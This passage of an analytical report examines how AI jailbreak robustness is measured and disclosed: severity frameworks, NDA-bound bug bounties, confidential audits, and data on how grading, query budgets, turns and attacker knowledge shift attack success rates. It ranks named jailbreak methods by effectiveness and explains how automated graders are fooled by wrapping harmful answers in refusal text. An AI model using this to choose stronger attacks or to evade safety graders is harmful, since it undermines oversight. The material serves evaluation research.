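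In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It closely resembles the CJS scale. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one. The framework scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each. The first two scores make up a severity rating and the other two a likelihood rating. These combine into a final rating from low to critical.

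The Forum gives capability gain more influence than the other components by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for them, which should reduce the problem with adding scores. It also defines the ends of each range fairly concretely. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if the model then performs about as well as it would without safeguards, and 3 for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign. It scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes enormous spending on queries, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. Query budgets and access to the system therefore count only as reasons for a low score. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. Until then it advises against relying on the ratings.

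## The case for limiting or doubting disclosure

There are good arguments for publishing less about robustness, or for expecting less from publication, even though security researchers, measurement specialists and the designers of severity scales all want reports to contain more. Some details in a full report could help attackers. A fully described test can still be a bad one, and small research groups lack the resources to meet every proposed requirement. An expert who inspects a company's systems in confidence may also learn more than the public could from any report.

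### What attackers could learn from a report

If a red team finds that a filter misses requests phrased in a particular way, a complete report would describe the filter and quote the requests. Anyone who read it could repeat the attack until the developer fixed the problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, warns that publishing everything about such a test would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook".

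The institute still makes transparency the default. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to state what the test was for, how they measured the result, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest. Under what it calls selective disclosure, they would withhold datasets with dangerous content, attack techniques that would help malicious users, and test questions that developers might train on.

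How much to withhold depends on the reader. The developer may need every detail of a jailbreak to fix it, and governments or other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls. The public gets a description that doesn't let anyone work out the attack. If evaluators withhold a dataset, they can still explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps add harmless invented examples.

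The institute doesn't go through the five conditions one by one, but its approach suggests dividing them like this:

| Condition | Reveals little | May reveal a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attackers had the full design, a summary or nothing | The design itself, such as what a filter looks for |
| Query budget | The largest number of requests per goal | The requests |
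| Turns | The largest number of turns | How a successful conversation led up to its request |
| Human or automated attackers | The number, skill and hours of the people; the general type of program | A new attack method, or the program that carries it out |
| Grading method | Who or what graded, the error rates and the threshold for success | A rubric containing correct answers to dangerous questions |

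The middle column covers most of what a reader needs to interpret an attack success rate (ASR). The query budget is the clearest case, because an attacker who learns that a test allowed 800 queries still doesn't know what to write in any of them.

Publishing a test's results can reveal more to attackers than publishing its conditions. If a model resists single-message attacks but fails in long conversations, reporting this shows attackers where to concentrate. Persistent attackers would probably find the weakness quickly anyway, but a business choosing a model might not.

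Grading instructions are harder to disclose safely. The institute wants evaluators to share the instructions they gave to human graders or to a grading model, but in a test about chemical weapons those instructions may describe a correct answer. Evaluators can keep them private and still publish how often the grader agreed with experts.

A company could also abuse selective disclosure. The institute tells evaluators to withhold from the public any protocol detail that could help malicious users, and a company embarrassed by a ten-query budget might claim that the budget is such a detail. Such a claim would be harder to make if reports had to list what they leave out and why.

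Keeping a safeguard's design secret offers some protection. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, failed more often when the attacker knew its design. But it still failed most of the time when the attacker didn't, and a developer who relied on secrecy would have had little reason to look for that failure.

Publishing test questions creates a separate problem, because a model trained on them will do well on the test without being any safer in general. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks this risk would fall substantially only if a large proportion of the test set were withheld. An evaluator can withhold those questions and still publish all the conditions in the middle column.

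### Good descriptions of bad tests

A developer could send each harmful request once, in plain English, count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, and then disclose all five conditions. The report would be complete but very poor evidence of robustness, and some readers might trust it more because it was complete.

A common standard also gives developers a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites Goodhart's law, which says that when people turn a measure into a target, they improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Suppose every report had to give the attack success rate after 100 attempts from one account. A developer could keep the measured rate from rising after 50 attempts by blocking each account after 50 suspicious requests, but an attacker with ten accounts could still make 500 attempts.

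A defence can work much better against some attacks than others. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, an attack that tries to make a model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. R2D2 also held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on that phrase. An evaluator who used only attacks like GCG would have overestimated R2D2's robustness.

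These are good reasons not to impose a single budget or attack on everyone, but they don't justify hiding the budget or attack a tester used. A reader who knows that R2D2's developers trained it against GCG can discount a good result against GCG. Developers also have less to gain from tuning a defence to one budget if a report gives the ASR at several. Brundage and colleagues want general goals to stay fixed while testing practices change, with auditors free to choose their own metrics. The Canadian institute likewise wants reporting templates to stay flexible.

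### What small groups can afford

Attacks on language models require a lot of computing. Even PAIR, which requires much less than GCG, can need 60 responses each from the target, the model that writes the attacks and the grader to test one harmful request.

Beyer and colleagues argue that safety evaluations are often too noisy for fair comparisons between attacks or defences, but they also give arguments against their own proposals. Commonly used test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. Larger sets would make experiments slower and could shut out university groups. A small set is also enough when the effect is large. One study showed with only 50 requests that attacks adapted to particular models could reach very high success rates.

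Careful sampling can help too. Other researchers found that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to closely estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. This is encouraging, but MMLU questions have fixed answers and the test doesn't involve anyone attacking the model.

Beyer and colleagues add that language may be too ambiguous for any grader to be fully objective, so researchers can only keep improving imperfect ones. They also point out that machine learning often advances despite poor measurements. For example, image generators improved rapidly even though critics complained that the usual metrics did not match human perception.

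The comparison with image generators isn't very reassuring for safeguards, because anyone can see that a generated hand has six fingers, but a weakness in a safeguard may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Image classifiers are a closer comparison, and Beyer and colleagues attribute the slow progress there partly to faulty evaluations.

Small test sets limit what a paper can claim. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. That is precise enough to refute a claim that the model is robust, but not to rank two defences with measured rates of 45% and 55%.

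Choosing a small, unusual set of requests may also move the cost elsewhere. Later researchers who want a fair comparison have to rerun all the earlier methods on the same requests and with the same settings. The guidelines in the paper try to avoid this duplicated work:

- Build larger and better test sets, and report statistical uncertainty.
- Avoid picking a subset of an existing test set. If the full set costs too much, use a subset that its creators defined in advance.
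- Standardise and document technical details, such as how the software formats prompts.
- Compare attacks at equal effort or at equal success rates. For defences, also report how often the model refuses harmless requests.
- Use several grading models, and check by hand that they still work on a new attack or defence. About 100 responses would do.
- Sample several responses under realistic settings, instead of always taking the model's most probable answer.

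Beyer and colleagues also want papers to distinguish attacks that get one graded response from those that get many.

Some of these guidelines are expensive to follow, but documenting the settings takes only a few lines of text, and the settings can change the results a good deal. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several reasonable configurations. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as prompt formatting and numerical precision, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. A small group that can't afford a larger test can still report which configuration it used.

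### Results that nobody can repeat

Even a perfect description of a test may not allow anyone to repeat it on a commercial model. The company can change the model or its filters at any time, and the answers vary between runs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the Jailbreak Rating Framework, makes this point in a report on third-party assessments. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric, which are often hard to obtain. Some techniques and infrastructure are also too sensitive to share.

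Still, readers can learn from a test's stated conditions that it allowed one attempt per goal, without rerunning it. They may depend on those conditions even more when they can't run the test themselves.

Robustness claims should expire because models change. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each certification list the model version, safety configuration and form of deployment it depends on, along with the changes that would require a new evaluation. A developer could add the same details to an ordinary attack success rate with almost no extra work.

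### Confidential verification and its assurance levels

Companies in other industries show their private records to independent auditors, who publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar system for the most capable AI. They argue that publication alone isn't enough because many important details are legitimately confidential, outsiders need expertise to interpret them, and companies shouldn't check their own work.

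The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far to trust an audit. The dates and costs below are rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume large investments in auditing methods.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can detect | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, with safety classifiers on or off; limited internal information | Glaring problems | Feasible now; $300,000–600,000 |
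| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of test logs, safety documents and staff; the model with any safeguard removed | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Early to mid-2026; about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant records and staff | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

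They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

For the claim "No universal jailbreak was found in N hours", an auditor at AAL-1 could do some red-teaming and read the company's description of its own search, but would mostly have to trust that description. At AAL-2, the auditor could look at samples of the test logs, repeat some of the company's tests and perhaps discover that it had left out a search with less favorable results. This is an advantage over publication, since a company can disclose all five conditions for its best result and leave out its other results.

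Auditors may also have secrets, such as tests that would lose their value if the company saw them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

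The Frontier Model Forum describes a more cautious form of outside checking. Its report covers practices that its member companies use or are considering, and it says that outsiders can do three kinds of work:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own assessment, by repeating tests, reviewing the methods or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- **Robustness** work means testing the safety claims with the outsiders' own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.
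- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff, and usually isn't meant as a check on the developer.

"Third parties tested the model" could refer to any of these, so a robustness report should specify which. Confirmation would be especially useful when a search finds nothing, because the Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence as a mistake that reviewers should catch.

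The Forum wants assessors to receive the minimum information necessary and leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen an investigation, and to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. Both groups have a stake in how much access auditors get. The Forum represents companies that auditors would examine, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research.

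### What readers lose when the checking is private

Under the auditing proposal, the full report would go to a company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. That summary could omit the query budget and the grading method, so readers might know that an expert was satisfied without knowing what kind of attack the model had withstood.

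They would then have to trust the auditor. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent, and Brundage and colleagues treat both as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't entirely solve this, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they examine.

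Having governments do the confidential testing doesn't remove the problem of trust. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that secret White House evaluations give worried people no real assurance and allow suspicion that companies won approval through political connections. It accepts that details useful for a cyberattack should stay secret.

However, companies can both publish and undergo audits. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that companies could and should publish more than they do. An auditor could confirm that a published query budget is accurate while keeping the queries private.

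### Non-disclosure agreements and self-grading

Secrecy can also suppress evidence that a robustness claim is wrong. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) examines what happens when outside researchers try to report jailbreaks they have found.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that make a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. Under its terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed, unless it expressly agrees.

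Outsiders can't infer from the participants' silence that nobody succeeded. The terms also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

The developer also judges how serious each report is, often with a rubric that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to underrate reports, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Legal liability may discourage companies from acknowledging reports at all, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

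Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, which tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for government bodies including the EU AI Office. FAR.AI could benefit if companies needed more outside testing, but it also has a reason not to offend developers, because it needs their cooperation for some of its work. Readers can check the essay's claims about NDAs against the companies' published terms. The claim that developers underrate reports rests more on incentives and the authors' own experience. The authors don't show that any developer used an NDA to protect a false robustness claim.

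The best argument for an NDA is that a jailbreak shouldn't become public before the developer can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree, but argue that a temporary embargo would achieve this. They would let developers use NDAs to keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

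They want developers to publish their severity rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. The CJS scale, Anthropic's published draft for rating cyber jailbreaks, is a step in this direction. For biological weapons, such a detailed rubric could help an attacker, so a developer might publish the severity levels but show the example answers only to vetted experts.

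For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company. It would also publish how many jailbreaks researchers had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center.

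Such a system still needs people who feel safe reporting what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators from legal action. Without them, a researcher testing a safeguard may break the company's usage policy just by trying to get a harmful answer.

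## How far the undisclosed conditions change a published figure

Disclosing the five conditions would matter little if they changed an attack success rate (ASR) by only a percentage point or two. Measuring the effect of one condition requires changing it while keeping the model, the harmful goals and the other four conditions the same. Few studies do this. The evidence on grading and query budgets is good, and most of it is from 2026, but comparisons of single-turn with multi-turn attacks, or of human with automated attacks, nearly always change something else as well.

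### Different graders, same responses

Grading is the easiest condition to isolate, because several graders can mark the same saved responses. Nguyen and colleagues used their three graders on eight jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, which are all small open-weight models. They tried 50 requests on each model, so every percentage for a single jailbreak below is out of 150:

| Jailbreak | Keyword grader | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style grader |
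|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The first attack, which translates requests into less common languages, ranks highest of the eight with the keyword grader and the classifier, but lowest with the StrongREJECT-style grader. Neither the classifier nor the StrongREJECT-style grader is consistently stricter than the other. The classifier counts far more successes for the translation attack, but none for DeepInception.

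StrongREJECT is a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, when many supposed jailbreaks were producing answers that didn't refuse but had little useful content. Under its instructions, the grader rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The grader also counts a response as a refusal, which scores zero, if it offers no specific help with the request, even if it sounds cooperative. This explains the 2.7%, since many responses to the translation attack only translated the request back into English.

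In other ways StrongREJECT is lenient. The grader is instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure, and a wrong answer can still score well if it is specific and convincing. Researchers also choose their own threshold for success. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, while *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counted any score of 0.25 or more as a success because that threshold agreed best with two experts' labels. An answer rated 2 out of 5 on both scales scores exactly 0.25, so it would count as a success only in *One-Shot is Enough*.

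Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so their table can't show which grader is right overall. They used Qwen3-30B both for the StrongREJECT-style grader and to help run two of the attacks, including PAP, and warn that this may have affected the grading.

The same grading procedure can produce very different figures depending on the pass criterion. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran a multi-turn attack on six frontier models and had a panel of other models grade the answers against a checklist. An answer met the lenient criterion if it passed at least one critical item, but met the strict one only if it passed them all, which required a complete answer with real values and concrete steps. The attack success rate was 97.6% to 100% under the lenient criterion and 66.7% to 78.6% under the strict one. With only 42 combinations of goal and model, one answer accounts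 for 2.4 percentage points, but the gap between the two criteria is much larger.

Both figures are legitimate. The lenient one is more useful for estimating how often a model provides anything useful, and the strict one for estimating how often it provides a complete procedure. If a report labels its figure only "ASR", readers have to guess which one it is.

### Checking graders against people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated graders on 596 responses from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark. Three people had already labelled the responses. One grader was a classifier that HarmBench's creators had trained for the job, and the other three were general chat models with short grading instructions.

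Precision is the share of a grader's reported successes that people agree with. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The last column of this table follows from Gao's precision, recall and counts:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR on the 596 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
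| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A developer could therefore report either 3% or 53% for the same responses. The two Qwen models look rather good on precision alone because they are usually right when they classify a response as a success, but they miss most of the successes.

The chat models' verdicts were also easy to change. Gao took responses that each grader had correctly marked as successes and added harmless text around them, without changing the harmful content. With the chat models, at least one of four such additions reversed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the responses, depending on the model. With the classifier, this happened for only 3.4%. Putting a sentence of refusal before a harmful answer was often enough. Gao says that a grader like this is "measuring politeness". Two people checked 80 of the altered responses and, after settling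 five disagreements, agreed that all 80 were still harmful.

The best search reversed 6.7% of the classifier's verdicts without access to its weights, while an attack that used the weights reversed 21 of 30. This result concerns access to the grader, not knowledge of the safeguards, but it matters for any paper that uses a public grader. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that an attack guided by the grader's score may come to score highly without getting any useful help.

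Gao's chat models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better graders would probably miss less. But the grader in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also had low recall. One annotator labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and found 494 successful attacks. The grader had found 402, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. Most of the 618 were hard cases, deliberately chosen because the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or abstained, so its error rates on the full set could be quite different. Even so, the annotator disagreed with 17 of the grader's 80 unanimous verdicts in the sample.

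A grader's error rates also change with the material it grades. According to Gao, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders agreed less with human labels when the attack, the model or the data changed. The accuracy a developer cites from a grader's original paper may therefore not apply to the new test.

### More queries

For *Fair ASR*, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University reran 11 published attacks with the same limit on target calls, which are responses from the model under test. Refusals, blocked requests and warm-up attempts all count towards the limit. The attack on a goal ends once the grader marks a response as a success. The researchers chose to count target calls because every attack of this kind must make them, anyone can count them, and providers restrict them through quotas and account suspensions. Other researchers have measured an attack's total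 computation, but outsiders can only estimate that for a commercial model.

The limit on calls had a large effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR of Best-of-N, an attack that keeps trying random variations of a request, rose from 43.5% at five calls to 96.0% at 100. The model, the 200 goals, the attack and the grader stayed the same, so the increase can be attributed to the extra calls. The ASR of TAP, a more elaborate attack, rose from 60.5% to 91.5%. TAP would therefore rank above Best-of-N in a paper that stopped at five calls, but below it in one that went on to 100.

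The reversal doesn't happen on every model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still well ahead at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. Averaged over the five models, the ranking at that limit was:

| Attack | Mean ASR with up to 100 calls |
|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack (8 calls at most) | 90.7% |
| CipherChat (5 calls at most) | 88.5% |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% |
| TAP | 70.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% |
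| PAIR | 60.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% |
| DeepInception (8 calls at most) | 24.1% |

CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception use fixed sets of hand-written templates, so they run out of new prompts after a few calls. Two of them still beat most of the attacks that use a language model to search for weaknesses. So testing a defence only against the more sophisticated attacks may miss more effective ones.

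Two attacks can make the same number of calls to the target and still take different amounts of effort. ReNeLLM needs few responses from the target but makes many calls to the attacker's own model, which the researchers counted separately. They left out the price of the calls and the labour of writing templates, and they haven't yet extended the protocol to multi-turn attacks. Stopping at the first marked success also means that a single grading error in up to 100 attempts can make an attack on a goal count as successful.

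Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna, although they changed two settings at once. In their main benchmark, an attack that rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. They then allowed each attack at most five candidate responses per goal. The rewriting attack's ASR fell to 16%, while DeepInception's rose to 66%.

The DeepInception comparison is a fair test of the budget because the only change was from one response per prompt to five. If every goal had had the same 32% chance each time, five independent responses would have raised the ASR to 85%. The actual ASR was 66%, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others. The rewriting attack went from five separate searches to one, so it lost both responses and starting points. If one search succeeds on 16% of goals, five independent ones would succeed on about 58%, close to the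 original 64%. Most of the drop may therefore come from having fewer searches, but the experiment can't confirm that.

How much a larger attempt budget raises the ASR also depends on the grader. When the same researchers repeated unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times, the ASR rose from zero to 100% when graded by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT-style grader. Some responses counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

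Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They do not establish how many of the extra successes are nonsense that the grader accepts, but their informal manual check points to a real weakness in this model.

### Budget and grader together on GPT-5

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a more recent commercial model. It ran five multi-turn attacks, each with its own grader and retry rules, on 159 HarmBench goals against targets including GPT-5 (August 2025).

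First they ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. Then they allowed at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. For both budgets they also calculated a second ASR, which counts a success only if three different graders agree on it. Combining their tables gives four figures for each attack on GPT-5:

| Attack | Original budget, own grader | Limited budget, own grader | Original budget, three graders | Limited budget, three graders |
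|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack ranks first of the five in the first column, at 81.1%, but third in the last, at 11.3%. Crescendo rises from last place to second, mostly because its figures hardly change. Someone who chose the attack with the highest ASR in the five original papers for a red-teaming exercise would have passed over two attacks that rank higher in the last column.

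The table also shows that no single number describes the effect of a budget. For Chain of Attack, the tighter limit lowers the success rate by 35 points with the attack's own grader and by less than 10 with all three graders, though both drops remove a little under half of the successes. For FITD, the proportions differ too, with 8% of successes lost by its own grader and 37% by all three.

Grading alone has its largest effect on GPT-4o, where FITD's ASR falls from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three graders must agree. But requiring agreement can only lower a figure, because the attack's own grader is one of the three. Without human labels, it isn't clear that the lower figure is more accurate. If one of the graders tends to miss successes, as Gao's chat models did, requiring its agreement will make the ASR too low. Some attacks also use their grader to decide when to stop, so an attack may have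 ended a conversation at an answer that only its own grader accepted, when it could have gone on to get one that all three accepted.

### More turns

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024) is a major source of the belief that conversations get past safeguards that stop single messages. The study compared expert red-teamers using a chat interface with six automated attacks, testing both against four defences. According to Ha and colleagues' account of the study, the experts had an attack success rate of 70.4% against a defence called CYGNET, while automated single-turn attacks such as AutoDAN had 0%. The experts' 537 successful conversations contained between five and six prompts on average.

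This was an important warning to anyone who tested defences with only single messages. But Li and colleagues both replaced programs with experts and replaced single messages with conversations, so the 70-point gap doesn't show which change mattered more.

Later comparisons use only automated attackers, and most of them have a similar problem. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports an ASR of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single messages. The attacker in a five-turn conversation gets five queries and sees the model's response to each. If five single messages each had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Real goals vary in difficulty, so the actual rate for five messages would probably be lower, but the extra attempts could explain much of the published gap.

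*MultiBreak* (2026) allows one attempt per goal and finds that the advantage of conversations over single messages grows with the number of turns. However, the single messages came from ADV-LLM, a separate attack generator, so the attacker changed along with the number of turns. In AMT-X, Shen and colleagues report an ASR of about 29% to 36% when the attack was kept in its early phases, compared with 97.6% when it could run to the end. The later phases use different techniques, so the limit removed those techniques as well as queries.

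Some of the newest models appear in Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They ran two multi-turn attacks for five turns on 159 goals, and gave five more turns to the conversations that had failed:

| Model | XTeaming, 5 turns | XTeaming, up to 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
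| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |

This is better evidence than most because the attack and the goals stay the same. The gains range from 4 to 22 points, much smaller than the differences in the other studies. They can't be negative, since only failed conversations continued. A second five-turn conversation might also have produced as large a gain as adding five turns to the first.

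Other results suggest that a long conversation isn't always necessary. Ha and colleagues took the human conversations collected by Li and colleagues and combined each one into a single message. The single messages did as well as the conversations or better, by up to 17.5 points. This comparison somewhat favours the single messages, because their score takes the best of three versions of each, while the original conversations got only one try. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. But if spreading an attack over several turns were important in itself, combining the turns should have made these attacks much weaker.

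Wei and colleagues measured something similar by replaying only the last few messages of successful attacks in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reproduce the result. For two-turn attacks, the reported averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases with one attack method and 64% with the other. For longer attacks, replaying may slightly underestimate how much history is needed, because each shorter version gets its own chance of succeeding by luck. The attacker may also have needed the early turns to discover what to ask later. A limit on turns could therefore slow the search for a new jailbreak but do little to prevent the reuse of a known one.

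Averages over many attacks can hide all of this. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make payments they weren't authorised to make. On the levels where the researchers compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks, 10 of about 38,200 single-turn attempts succeeded, as did 130 of about 36,400 multi-turn attempts. The multi-turn rate was fourteen times as high, but 112 of the 130 successes came from one technique, in one category of attack and one cluster of sessions. In the other categories combined, the rates were 0.02% for single-turn attempts and 0.05% for multi-turn attempts. The researchers don't generalise from this to other domains, but they recommend reporting the effect of multiple turns separately for each technique.

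### People, and knowledge of the defence

None of these studies gives people and programs the same number of queries and turns. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran comes closest. In every scenario, at least one of several hundred people succeeded, while a single run of a program succeeded in 69% of them. A fair comparison would give individual people and a program the same interface, information and message limit. It would also report each person's results, since a team's best member may do far better than its average member.

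The MELON comparison is still the only one that isolates the effect of knowing the defence. The attack success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker had the paper and the code. The gaps between static and adaptive attacks in the same study are much larger, but they also reflect a better attack and hundreds of extra queries. MELON was already failing most of the time before the attacker had the paper and the code, and a defence that depends more heavily on secrecy could lose far more than 19 points.

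### The size of each effect

| Condition | Largest well-supported change in ASR | Direction | Source | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading method | 2.7% to 96.0% on three small models | Higher if the grader only looks for refusals | Nguyen and colleagues | Good on the size of the gap; no human labels for most responses |
| Query budget | 43.5% to 96.0% between 5 and 100 calls, on Llama 3.1 8B | Higher with more queries | *Fair ASR* | Good for single-turn attacks; multi-turn studies change several limits together |
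| Turns | 32.7% to 54.7% with five more turns, on Llama 3.3 70B | Usually higher with more turns | Wei and colleagues | Fair; the extra turns are also extra queries |
| Human or automated attackers | 69% to 100% of 29 scenarios | Higher with many people than with one run of a program | Nasr and colleagues | Weak; unequal numbers of attempts and unequal information |
| Attacker's knowledge | 76% to 95% on MELON | Higher with full knowledge | Nasr and colleagues | Controlled, but only one defence |

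The figures in the table are large partly because researchers looked for cases where a condition matters. Crescendo's ASR on GPT-5 hardly changed with the budget, so a reader can't assume that an undisclosed condition shifted a particular result by 50 points, though they can't rule it out without the disclosure.

### Correcting a figure or rerunning the test

Grading is the easiest condition to correct afterwards. If the testers kept the responses, anyone with access to them can apply a better grader without running new attacks. The new figure is reliable if the original grader had no influence on the attack. If the attack used the grader's verdicts to choose its next message or decide when to stop, regrading shows how many of the old successes were real, but not what the attack would have achieved with the better grader.

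If the responses are gone, a correction has to rely on the grader's error rates. Gao proposes multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this turns 53% into 44%, close to the 45% that people found. It makes matters worse for the chat models, whose figures are already too low. Dividing the result by the recall as well gives

true ASR = reported ASR × precision / recall

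which is exact for the labelled responses.

Precision depends on how common successes are. The classifier marked about 16% of Gao's harmless responses as successes. On a model with a true ASR of 1%, a grader with the same error rates would produce a measured ASR of about 17%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only reduce it to 14%. Correcting for grader errors with true and false positive rates avoids this problem, provided those rates were measured on similar attacks and models.

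Readers can partly correct for differences in attempt budgets. If a log shows which attempt first succeeded on each goal, they can calculate the ASR for any smaller number of attempts, as long as the attack would have made the same early attempts under a tighter limit. Estimating the ASR for a larger number requires a statistical prediction like the one in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, which assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from one attempt to the next.

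Measuring the effect of the other three conditions requires rerunning the test. Nobody can calculate a multi-turn ASR from a single-turn one, or what an expert would have found where a script failed. If the grading is sound, a reader who knows that the testers used only single messages and an uninformed attacker can still treat the ASR as a lower bound on what a stronger attacker would achieve.

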